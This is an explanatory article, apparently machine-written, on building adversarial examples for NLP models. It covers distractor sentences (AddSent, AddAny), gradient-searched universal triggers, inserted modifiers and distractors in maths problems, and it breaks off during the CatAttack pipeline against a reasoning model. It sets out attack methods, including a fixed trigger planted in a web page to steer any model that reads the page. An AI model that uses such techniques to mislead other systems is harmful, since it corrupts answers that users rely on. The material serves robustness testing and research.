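# Generating adversarial examples for NLP models: distractor sentences, paraphrases and rule-breaking data

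## What is an adversarial example in text, and when does it count?

An adversarial example for an NLP model is an input built or selected to make the model give a wrong output, even though a competent reader would give the right one. The model under attack is called the target model. Researchers build these inputs mostly to test whether a model with a high test score can read or is relying on shortcuts, and sometimes to find weaknesses in a working system that a hostile user could exploit. They can add a sentence that doesn't affect the answer, reword the input, or write an input that breaks a logical rule or a condition of the task.

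The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the earliest known adversarial examples to 1988 and work on fooling spam filters to 2004. The name comes from image recognition.

### Why text is harder than images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a "hardly perceptible" change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different pictures, an effect now known as transfer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to find such changes. Their method computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value increases the model's error, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases the error. In their best-known demonstration,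 the shift was the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit pixel.

Such small shifts matter because they add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction moves the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. Since nobody can see the change to the input, the correct label stays the same.

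A small edit to a text is not guaranteed to preserve the correct answer. No word lies halfway between two others, and TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* (a guide to an open-source library for attacking language models) points out that two texts a reader cannot tell apart are the same text. Changing a single word can also reverse the meaning, for example when "You need to install Ubuntu" becomes "You need to uninstall Ubuntu". Anyone who edits a text therefore has to establish the correct answer again afterward.

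People disagree about how strictly an adversarial edit must preserve meaning. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) says that in translation and similar tasks, the edit should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), includes an attack that fails this test. It changed "Save me it's over 100°F" to "102°F", and an English-to-German system then put 22°C in its translation. The edit changed the meaning of the source, whereas replacing "over" with "above" would have preserved it. But any bilingual reader knows how the new sentence should be translated and can see that 22°C is wrong. An adversarial example needs a known correct answer, and preserving the meaning is one way to get it.

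Typos and look-alike letters are character-level noise, which *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes from attacks that swap whole words.

### Adversarial accuracy

The definition that suits text best comes from reading comprehension, where a model receives a passage and a question about it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected 107,785 questions that crowdworkers had written about 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, meaning a stretch of words copied from the passage. An invented example in the same style:

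> The museum opened in Oslo in 1952 and moved to Bergen in 1970.
>
> When did the museum open?

The answer is "1952". A model that returns "in 1952" scores zero on exact match, which seems harsh, so SQuAD also has an F1 score that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Half of the words in "in 1952" are correct (a precision of 1/2), and the prediction contains the whole true answer (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 2/3. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. People scored 86.8% F1 on the test set.

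Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, start from the ordinary average of this score. Write $p$ for the passage, $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer, $f$ for the model and $v$ for the F1 score of its prediction. Over a test set $D$, standard accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big((p,q,a), f\big).$$

An adversary $A$ is a function that takes a triple $(p,q,a)$, and optionally the model as well, and returns a new triple $(p',q',a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the model's average score on the new triples:

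$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f), f\big).$$

The number means little unless the adversary meets two requirements. First, the new triple must be valid, meaning that a human reader would judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$. Without this rule, an adversary could change 1952 to 1962 in the passage, leave "1952" in the answer key, and mark every careful reader wrong. Second, the new triple must be "close" to the original, a term Jia and Liang define only loosely. Without this rule, an adversary could drop the museum and ask about Norwegian tax law instead. The model might score low, but the score would not measure how secure its answer about the museum had been.

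Validity can be measured by having people take the altered test too. Jia and Liang's crowdworkers scored 92.6% F1 on the original questions and 89.2% when the passage also contained a randomly chosen distractor sentence (added text that does not change the correct answer). If a model loses far more than those 3.4 points, faulty examples are unlikely to be the main reason.

Many later papers report an attack success rate instead, which depends on which examples are counted in the denominator. TextAttack's guide describes an attack on a classifier of film reviews. The model labelled 157 of 200 reviews correctly before the attack, and the attack made it mislabel 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. Only 29 of the 200 reviews were still labelled correctly after the attack, so accuracy under attack was 14.5%. Dividing the 128 successes by all 200 reviews would give a success rate of 64%.

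Definitions also differ on whether a successful attack must make the model's output wrong or only change it. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) look for an input $X'$ that preserves the content of $X$ but for which $f(X') \neq f(X)$, so a changed output is enough. The new output is wrong if the model was right about $X$ and the rewording actually preserved the content. But if the model was wrong about $X$, a successful attack may correct it.

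### Oversensitivity and overstability

The image attacks exploit oversensitivity, in which the output changes although the meaning of the input has not. Jia and Liang argued that the reading systems of 2017 had the opposite fault, overstability, in which a model does not respond to an edit that changes the meaning. They illustrate this with two sentences, one about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and the other about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. A reader sees different facts about different people, but a model that relies on matching words may treat the sentences as interchangeable.

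The term "overstability" can be confusing, because a model that falls for a distractor sentence changes its answer when the correct answer has stayed the same. The term refers to how the model treats the distractor itself. Someone has altered a sentence that would answer the question so that it no longer does, but the model still treats it as an answer.

One model can be both oversensitive and overstable. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested a system trained to reply to messages in technical-support chats. They scored its replies by how well the technical verbs matched those in the human reply. On ordinary messages the system got an F1 of 5.94 out of 100. When a neural paraphraser reworded the messages, the score fell to 4.25, which shows oversensitivity. When Niu and Bansal negated the main verb, so that "I want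 some coffee" would become "I don't want some coffee", the score was 6.06, not statistically different from the score on ordinary messages. It should have fallen, because the reference replies answered the messages without the "not". The system performed poorly even on ordinary messages, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the two faults than as a measure of how common they are.

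*DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension test, has separate sets of questions for oversensitivity and overstability. Its baseline models' scores fell noticeably more on the overstability questions, which fits Jia and Liang's diagnosis.

### Three other tasks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of 570,152 such pairs. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For instance, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". Models are scored on the share of pairs they label correctly.

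A fact verification system gets a claim and has to find the evidence itself. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia, each labelled Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, and confirming it takes two articles, one on the riots and one on Los Angeles County. For Supported and Refuted claims, a system earns credit only if it returns the right evidence as well as the right label. The best early system scored 31.87% under this rule and 50.91% without it.

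GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school maths word problems from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and only the final number is scored. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets six.

None of these answer keys is perfect. When five people labelled the same SNLI pair, all five agreed 58% of the time and at least three agreed 98% of the time. The FEVER team rechecked 227 of its own examples and found 91.2% fully correct; most of the errors were in the evidence rather than the label. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems are broken. An altered example can therefore be invalid because the original was, and a fair estimate of how often an attack produces bad examples would allow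 for that.

### What the builder can see of the model

Attacks also differ in how much access they need. Attackers with white-box access have the model's weights and can compute gradients, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did for images. A word can't be changed slightly, so in text they use the gradient to rank replacements. Roth and colleagues describe two steps in the attack that produced the 22°C translation. The attackers used the gradient to make a rough estimate of how much each possible substitution would raise the error, then tried the most promising few directly. The estimate assumes that the model behaves almost linearly near the input, which is probably false, but the search usually succeeds anyway.

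Black-box access means sending inputs and looking at outputs. Some systems return a probability for each possible answer, which helps guide the search. If an edit cuts the probability of "1952" from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still right, but the builder knows to keep that edit and try another on top of it. NIST calls these attacks score-based, and other authors speak of soft labels. If the system returns only its final answer (a decision-based or hard-label attack), the builder can't see partial progress, because the output stays the same through many edits and then flips. The number of queries then becomes the main constraint, and Liang and colleagues compared methods with a limit of 100.

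A builder can also create adversarial examples without using the target model, either by attacking a substitute model and relying on the examples to transfer, or by writing examples from a hunch about what models get wrong. Jia and Liang took the second approach in one version of AddSent, their method for writing distractor sentences.

Adversarial accuracy therefore measures how a model performs against one adversary, the $A$ in the formula, with one kind of access. A model that scores well against a weak adversary may still do badly against a stronger one.

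### One passage, three strategies

The museum passage is short enough to try all three strategies on.

To add a distractor sentence, the builder appends "The library opened in Oslo in 1961" to the passage and leaves the question unchanged. The builder knows the correct answer is still "1952" because the new sentence is about a library, and the question is about the museum. A model that answers "1961" has matched "opened in" and a year without identifying what opened. If the new sentence had been about "the gallery", a reasonable reader might take the gallery and the museum to be the same place, and the example would no longer be valid.

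A paraphrase rewords a text without changing its meaning. "In what year did the museum first welcome visitors?" should also get "1952". Here the builder knows the right answer only by judging that the two questions mean the same thing, and that is easy to get wrong. "When was the museum founded?" sounds equivalent, but a museum can be founded years before it opens, so the passage no longer establishes the answer.

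The last strategy breaks a condition of the task, in this case that the passage contains the answer. The builder asks "When did the museum close?" The original answer doesn't carry over, so the builder reads the passage, finds no closing date, and concludes that the model should decline to answer. A model that replies "1952" shows overstability again, because it has answered as if the question said "open" instead of "close". The reply "1970" is easier to defend, since the move to Bergen presumably meant closing in Oslo, so "When did the museum close for good?" would be a safer question.

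The example also assumes a model that can decline to answer. Systems for the original SQuAD always had to pick a span, so they could not have got this question right. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added over 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage, and a system has to abstain on those. A related approach needs no answer key. If a model answers yes to both "Did the museum open before 1960?" and "Did it open in 1960 or later?", at least one answer is wrong, whatever the date.

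## How do you write a distracting sentence that leaves the answer unchanged?

A person can write the library sentence for the museum passage in a few seconds, but testing a model on a thousand questions takes a procedure that produces such sentences in bulk, and some assurance that none of them accidentally answers the question. In Jia and Liang's procedure, the new sentence $s$ always goes at the end of the passage, so $(p,q,a)$ becomes $(p+s,q,a)$. The original passage stays intact, so only $s$ needs checking, and the example is valid as long as $s$ doesn't contradict the correct answer.

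Inserting the sentence mid-passage is riskier, because a sentence often depends on the one before it. Suppose a passage reads "The museum opened in Oslo in 1952. It moved to Bergen in 1970." If the builder puts "The library opened in Oslo in 1961" between the two, "It" seems to mean the library, and the passage no longer answers a question about the museum's move. Putting the distractor sentence first avoids that problem, but readers expect a paragraph to open with its topic. Jia and Liang admit that choosing the end over the beginning was "somewhat arbitrary".

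The restriction doesn't weaken the attack much. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, moved the distractors around for a reading system that scored 84.65 F1 on ordinary questions. It scored 42.45 with the distractor at the end, 41.46 with it at the front and 40.48 with it in a random place. Some of the small extra drop in the random condition may even come from broken pronouns. (A model that has trained on such passages is another matter, because it can learn to ignore the last sentence.)

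### AddSent in four steps

Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, starts from the question. Their running example is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The first step changes the question so that the old answer no longer fits. AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word that has the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words used in similar contexts close together. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" This change makes the final sentence safe to add, because a statement about NBC's foreign business can't contradict a fact about ABC's domestic business.

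The next step is to choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and picked one fake answer for each by hand, so the fake answer for a person is always "Jeff Dean". In the running example, the software classifies the correct answer only as a proper noun, so the fake answer is "Central Park".

The third step turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammar rules. One rule rewrites "what [noun] [verb phrase]?" as "The [noun] of [answer] [verb phrase]", which gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." The statement is false, but that doesn't matter because the task is to answer from the passage.

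Rules like these often produce bad English, so in the fourth step five crowdworkers independently correct the sentence, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent then tests each remaining version on the target model and keeps the one that makes the model give its worst answer.

AddSent returns the original example if the first step finds nothing to change or the last step removes every version. The scores below therefore include some questions with no distractor.

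### Doing without the model, or without grammar

AddSent needs a few queries to the target model. Its variant AddOneSent needs none because it picks one of the approved sentences at random, so the test is the same for every model.

AddAny gives up grammar instead. It builds a string of ten words by trial and error:

1. Fill the ten positions with random words from a list of the 1,000 most frequent English words.
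2. Visit the positions in random order. At each one, try 20 random common words and every word in the question.
3. Add each resulting string to the passage, query the model, and keep the word that lowers the expected F1 most.
4. Stop when the model's top answer has no word in common with the correct one. Otherwise continue for up to six rounds, adding four more random starting strings after the third.

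Expected F1 is the average F1 over all the answers the model considers, weighted by the probability it gives each:

$$\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid p+s, q)\,\mathrm{F1}(\hat a, a).$$

AddAny is a score-based attack, so it works only on models whose output probabilities the attacker can see, and it may need thousands of queries for a single question. To limit the number of queries, Jia and Liang ran their experiments on 1,000 randomly chosen SQuAD questions.

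AddAny does not check that the added text leaves the answer unchanged. Its strings are gibberish full of words from the question, so they rarely contradict anything. To test whether the question words were essential, Jia and Liang also ran AddCommon, the same search restricted to the list of common words.

### How far the scores fell

They developed the methods on four models, the single and ensemble versions of two neural reading systems, Match-LSTM and BiDAF. An ensemble combines several trained copies of a model.

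| Method | What it adds | What it needs from the model | Mean F1, four models | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | one random approved sentence | nothing | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | the most damaging approved sentence | final answers | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | ten common words | answer probabilities | 46.1 | not tested |
| AddAny | ten common or question words | answer probabilities | 6.7 | not tested |

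Jia and Liang developed AddSent using four models, so they tested whether it also worked on twelve other published systems. Across all sixteen, mean F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The most resistant system, Mnemonic Reader, dropped from 78.5 to 46.6. Jia and Liang suggest that it did better because it compares distant parts of the passage and so collects more evidence for the right answer, but they didn't test this.

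Most of the 13.1-point drop in the human score under AddSent comes from the scoring method, not from distractors fooling people. Up to five versions of each question go to different groups of three people, and only the worst result counts, so ordinary mistakes accumulate. If each group errs on 5% of questions regardless of the passage, the chance that at least one of five groups errs on a question is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. AddOneSent uses only one version of each question, so its human score of 89.2 is the fairer figure. Also, when people who had been right on the original passage went wrong under AddSent, they picked something from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

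A like-for-like comparison uses AddOneSent for both models and people. The sixteen systems average 46.6 F1 on it, a drop of about 29 points, compared with 3.4 for people.

Jia and Liang also read 100 of the AddSent examples that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. In one, the added sentence could pass as an answer to the question because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which didn't change the meaning. Seven had small grammar mistakes that didn't make them hard to read. In a similar check of 100 AddAny strings, they found none that contradicted the answer.

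Only one example in a hundred was bad, but that rate comes from the failures of a weak model. As models improve, they get more of the valid examples right, so invalid ones make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Wang and Bansal saw signs of this in a system they had trained to resist distractors. In the 46 errors where it still chose the added sentence, the main causes were swapped names and malformed distractors that did answer the question, so choosing one of those distractors was not a mistake. They don't say how many of the 46 involved malformed distractors.

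### What the models were matching

Jia and Liang looked at the questions that the four models had answered exactly right before the attack and wrong after it. In 96.6% of these cases, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. If the models had failed simply because a longer passage is harder to read, the wrong answers would have been scattered throughout the passage.

The models seem to have picked whichever sentence looked most like the question. One question asked how Kenya curbs corruption, the distractor was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption". Of the 100 failures that Jia and Liang read, 75 involved a changed name, 33 an antonym and 17 a changed number or date, and some involved more than one.

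Two patterns in the BiDAF ensemble's results support this explanation. Of the questions the model still got right, 41.5% shared an exact run of four words with the original passage, against 21.0% of those it now got wrong. With such an overlap, the true sentence could match the question's wording closely, as the distractor does. The successes also included more short questions, with 32.7% having eight words or fewer, against 11.8% of the failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which may be enough to make the distractor look irrelevant when the question is short, whereas a long question keeps most of its wording.

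Overlap with the question can't fully explain the drop in scores, though. AddCommon doesn't deliberately use words from the question, but it still cut the mean score by almost 30 points.

AddSent's sentences transfer between models better than AddAny's strings do. The sentences AddSent selected to fool the single Match-LSTM model reduced the single BiDAF model to 40.3 F1, compared with 45.7 on randomly chosen sentences and 34.3 on sentences selected against BiDAF itself. A sentence that fools one model therefore tends to be hard for others too. AddAny's strings built against the single Match-LSTM model left BiDAF at 57.1 F1, while those built against BiDAF itself took it down to 4.8. AddAny's search had mostly found oddities of one particular set of weights, so the 6.7 in the table describes what an attacker can do with thousands of queries to that exact model.

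AddSent is still a standard test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) includes it among the adversarial question-answering sets on which Llama 3 scored substantially lower than on ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) found that ELECTRA-base, a small pretrained model with no adversarial training, scored 85.46% exact match on SQuAD and 68.90% on AddSent.

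### One trigger for many inputs

AddAny needs thousands of queries to find a string that works for one question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a trigger, a single fixed string that would make a model give a wrong answer, chosen in advance, to every question of a given kind. Someone with such a string could paste it into a web page and affect any answer a model took from that page, with no further access to the model.

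Finding the trigger does require the model's weights. Write $t$ for the trigger, $x$ for an input, $\tilde y$ for the output the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to producing $\tilde y$. The aim is a trigger with the lowest average loss over all inputs:

$$\arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y, f(t;x))\big].$$

The search uses the gradient to rank replacements, as the 22°C translation attack did. It borrows its estimate of each word's effect from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), who introduced it in *HotFlip* to choose single-character changes. Inside the model each word is a vector. If the current word at position $i$ has the vector $e_i$, then replacing it with a word whose vector is $e'$ changes the loss by roughly

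$$(e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}.$$

In a two-dimensional example, the current word is at $(1,0)$ and the gradient is $(2,-1)$. Replacing it with a candidate word at $(0,1)$ means a move of $(-1,1)$, with an estimated change of $-2-1=-3$. A candidate at $(1,1)$ means a move of $(0,1)$, with an estimated change of $-1$. The first candidate looks better because its estimated decrease is larger. Ranking the whole vocabulary this way takes one gradient computation, whereas testing the words directly would take a separate run of the model for each.

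Wallace and colleagues make the trigger universal by averaging the gradient over a batch of inputs, so a word ranks highly only if it helps across the batch. They start with "the" repeated to the chosen length and attach it to every input in the batch. For SQuAD, they then take the 20 most promising candidates at each position, measure the actual loss for combinations of them, and keep the best five. They repeat this with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

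Wallace and colleagues put their SQuAD triggers at the front of the passage. Each trigger contained a fixed target answer, and they searched only for the words around it. For questions beginning with "when", the target was "january 2014" and the resulting trigger was "; its time about january 2014 when may did british". They built the triggers on 2,000 questions held out from the training data and tested them on SQuAD's development set. They measured success as the share of all questions of that type for which the model returned exactly the target answer, and they included questions the model would have got wrong without the trigger.

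| Question type | Questions | Target answer alone, BiDAF | Full trigger, BiDAF | Full trigger, QANet | Full trigger, BiDAF with ELMo | Full trigger, BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

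The search used only plain BiDAF, so the last three columns measure transfer to a different architecture (QANet) and to two BiDAF versions that represent words differently. The triggers transfer unevenly, and some of the apparent transfer occurs without the trigger words. Adding only "january 2014" to the passage fooled QANet on 19.2% of the "when" questions, so the eight words and symbols chosen to surround the date added less than two percentage points to that rate.

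On BiDAF itself, the words around the trigger's answer matter much more than the answer. When Wallace and colleagues changed only "new york" to "los angeles" in the "where" trigger, its success rate rose from 46.7% to 49.2%. When they cut every question down to its first word, such as "When?" or "Who?", the triggers worked on 100% of the "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of the "why" questions. The model was selecting a phrase of the right type in the right kind of surroundings, and the trigger supplied both. The success rate on full questions presumably stays below half because the other words in the question sometimes lead the model to a different answer.

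Wallace and colleagues report no human test of the altered inputs. This hardly matters for SQuAD, where an extra sentence only adds text to search and few readers would take the "when" trigger for a statement about anything. It matters more for natural language inference (NLI), where an extra word in the second sentence can become part of the claim the model has to judge. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the entailed pairs as contradictions. The word works because of a flaw in the training data, SNLI, where it has a stronger statistical association with the contradiction label than any other word in the second sentences. But a reader who sees "nobody" in front of "some men are playing a sport" might also take it as a clumsy denial, which would make "contradiction" a reasonable answer. The trigger "championship" has a similar problem. It mostly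 pushed entailed pairs to "neutral", and a first sentence that mentions no championship arguably doesn't support a second one that does.

Triggers like these are also easy to notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used a text generator to keep the search close to ordinary English phrases. The resulting triggers were harder for both people and automatic detectors to identify.

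### Replacing the crowdworkers

Gradient search avoids the paid editors that AddSent needs to produce readable sentences, but its output is gibberish. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) tries to make that output readable. Like AddSent, it turns the question into a statement with a wrong answer, so "Who ended the series in 1989?" becomes "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989." A neural network converts that sentence into a vector, the search shifts the vector by small amounts until the target model gives the wrong answer, and a second network turns the vector back into words. The grammatical structure of the original sentence guides this last step, which keeps the output close to English. In this example, the output was "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the target model changed its answer from Jonathan Powell, the BBC controller named in the passage, to Donald Trump.

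An automatic rule replaces the human filter by requiring that the new sentence share no words with the sentence that contains the correct answer. The search continues until it finds a sentence that qualifies or runs out of steps. The rule takes almost no effort to apply, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. For example, "It first welcomed visitors during 1961" shares no words with "The museum opened in Oslo in 1952" in the museum passage but contradicts it, which AddSent's human filter would probably have caught.

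### Inserting phrases inside a sentence

Appending a sentence works when the input is a long passage, but many tasks give the model only a sentence or two, so the distracting text has to go inside them. In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) insert modifiers, such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people". They acknowledge that insertion is more likely to spoil an example than swapping words, and much of their method is designed to reduce this risk.

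A parser splits each sentence into its parts, and hand-written templates list which parts can take an adverb phrase, a prepositional phrase, an appositive (a renaming phrase, as in "my brother, a dentist") or a clause. A part that already has one type of modifier can't get another of that type. A neural text generator, pretrained on a large collection of sentences, then proposes modifiers for the chosen part. The method steers the generator towards modifiers that lower the target model's confidence in the correct label, but doesn't change the generator's trained weights, because retuning them tends to ruin the grammar. If several versions fool the target model, the method returns the one that reads most fluently according to GPT-2, a language model. It needs at most 240 queries per sentence pair and only black-box access.

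For tasks that compare two sentences, Shao and colleagues add a rule to keep the label correct. When one sentence entails the other, or both ask the same thing, they modify only a phrase that appears in both sentences, and add the same modifier to each. In one of their examples, two questions ask about vehicle accessories that "most people" don't know about. Adding "whom I interviewed" after "most people" in both leaves the questions as equivalent as before, but BERT stopped recognising them as paraphrases.

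| BERT's accuracy | Inference (SNLI) | Question pairs (Quora) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test examples | 90.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| After AdvExpander | 27.2% | 44.2% | 16.4% |
| Original examples of above-average length | 89.9% | 96.4% | 87.9% |

The last row shows that input length alone doesn't explain the attack's success, because BERT does well on natural examples longer than the average successful adversarial example. The middle row understates the attack's effect because it includes examples that AdvExpander left unchanged when it found no safe place to insert anything. Without those, accuracy was 6.2% on SNLI and 37.1% on the question pairs.

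Insertion also gets past defences against word swaps. Shao and colleagues attacked two film-review classifiers, one plain and one trained to withstand word swaps. The hardened classifier was more accurate than the plain one under TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms (10.0% against 0.4%), but less accurate under AdvExpander, which inserts text (6.6% against 10.9%).

To check validity, Shao and colleagues took 200 adversarial examples from each of two datasets, had three crowdworkers label each example, and used the majority vote. Human accuracy was 80.0% on the question pairs and 84.5% on the film reviews, compared with 85.0% and 88.0% on the originals. It was lower on TextFooler's question pairs, at 71.5%, and about the same on its film reviews, at 84.0%.

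They ran no such check on SNLI, where expansion is probably most likely to change the answer. The rule about matching modifiers covers only entailed pairs, so in a contradictory pair AdvExpander may expand one sentence and leave the other alone. "A man is asleep on a bench" contradicts "The man is awake" if both sentences describe the same man. If the second becomes "The man behind the counter is awake", there may be two men, and "neutral" is a valid answer. Some of BERT's errors on SNLI may therefore be correct readings of a changed pair, and we can't tell how many from the 27.2% figure.

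## Do irrelevant sentences still mislead current models?

The reading systems that AddSent fooled mostly relied on matching words. A current language model can work through a problem in steps before it answers, so it may identify a sentence as irrelevant. Irrelevant text still lowers scores in most tests, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half of the score. The size of the loss depends largely on how closely the added text resembles the information needed to answer.

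### Extra facts in maths problems

Many of the newer tests use school maths problems. Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC in 2023 by adding irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems, using templates for facts such as a person's age, height or shoe size. The NoOp set of GSM-Symbolic, from 2024, adds sentences that seem relevant but require no operation. In the problem about Beth's cookies, such a sentence might be "Five of the cookies were a little smaller than the rest", and a model misled by it would subtract five. Both sets considerably lowered the scores of the models available at the time.

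Template sentences are often easy to dismiss, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, point out. One problem from an earlier set asks how many cats a pet shop has left after a sale, and mentions that the humidity rose to 70%. A model that has seen a few of these can learn that humidity never matters. Yang and colleagues have a large language model (LLM) write the extra sentence instead, in five steps:

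1. The LLM gets a problem with its worked solution and adds one condition that leaves the solution unchanged.
2. A checker asks whether the condition brings in a new number or quantity. "His bike is blue and gray" fails.
3. It asks whether the condition makes the problem harder.
4. It asks whether the condition fits the story and concerns things already in it.
5. It looks for faults such as unclear pronouns, or giveaways like "but he doesn't buy any".

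When a condition fails a check, the checker sends its explanation back to the writer, which tries again. In one finished problem, Albert eats two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and the added sentence gives the size of a medium pizza. The answer is still 48, so the original solution still applies.

However, all the checkers are LLMs, and some of the conditions are not really irrelevant. In an example that Yang and colleagues show to the writer, five friends split a restaurant bill, and the added condition is a $5 service fee on bills over $26. The bill comes to $25, so the fee doesn't apply, but a reader has to work out the bill to know that. A model that gets this wrong may have made an arithmetic mistake without being distracted.

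Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, added a human check. They started from 1,250 maths problems in Bangla, from two multilingual collections called MGSM and MSVAMP, and made three versions of each. In terms of Beth's cookies, the three kinds of distractor would be:

- **Related entity:** "Her neighbour baked 30 cookies."
- **Orthogonal attribute:** "Each cookie weighs 40 grams."
- **Null-effect event:** "Beth planned to bake another dozen but ran out of flour."

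GPT-4.1 and then a native Bangla speaker with mathematical training checked that the answer had stayed the same, and 3,685 of the 3,750 possible versions passed. Related-entity sentences did the most damage, with error rates between 46% and 94% depending on the kind of model. Null-effect events produced error rates of 27% to 86%, even though they contain just the sort of giveaway that Yang and colleagues ban for being too easy. (These rates include problems that the models would have got wrong anyway.)

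| Model | How it answers | MGSM, original → with distractor | MSVAMP, original → with distractor | Average output, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | short worked solution | 38.4% → 13.7% | 53.7% → 13.0% | 636 |
| Gemma 3 12B | short worked solution | 76.8% → 54.3% | 72.3% → 48.7% | 599 |
| Qwen 3 4B | long reasoning | 82.8% → 62.9% | 78.2% → 63.1% | 3,140 |
| Qwen 3 8B | long reasoning | 88.0% → 70.5% | 81.1% → 66.9% | 3,128 |
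| Gemma 3 12B, trained with DAGGER | calculation graph | 78.4% → 64.0% | 78.8% → 66.8% | 359 |

The two Qwen 3 models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They lost 14 to 20 points, compared with up to 41 for the standard models, but wrote about five times as many tokens (words or pieces of words).

DAGGER, the method in the last row, aims for the same resistance to distractors with less output. The model writes a graph in which each quantity is a node, marked as relevant or a distractor, and links show which calculation uses which quantity. A program then computes the answer using only the nodes that lead to it, so a cookie's weight can't enter a calculation of how many cookies there are. The trained model comes close to Qwen 3 8B with about a ninth of the output. Part of the benefit comes from the format alone. When Al Nazi and colleagues asked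 Gemma 3 12B for a graph without DAGGER's training, distractors lowered its accuracy by about 13 points instead of about 23. However, its accuracy on the original MGSM problems also fell, from 76.8% to 60.4%.

### CatAttack

All of these methods fit the extra sentence to the problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, instead looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to the end of any maths problem. Wallace and colleagues had similarly searched for one trigger for every "when" question, but their search needed the target model's weights. The new method, CatAttack, needs only models' answers, most of which come from a cheaper model.

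The intended target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that is slow and expensive to query. As a proxy, Rajeev and colleagues used DeepSeek V3, a weaker model from the same family that answers without the long chain of thought. The procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o, the attacker, adds words before or after a problem and leaves the original wording alone. It also criticises its own draft and revises it if the problem has changed.
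2. V3 answers the altered problem.
3. A judge model compares V3's answer with the correct one. If V3 was right, the attacker sees the failed attempt and tries again, up to 20 times.
4. The versions that fooled V3 go to R1.
5. People read the versions that also fooled R1, check that each problem still means the same, and solve it themselves.

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Sampled | 2,000 |
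| V3 answers the original correctly | 1,618 |
| V3 gets an altered version wrong | 574 (35% of 1,618) |
| R1 gets that version wrong too | 114 (20% of 574) |
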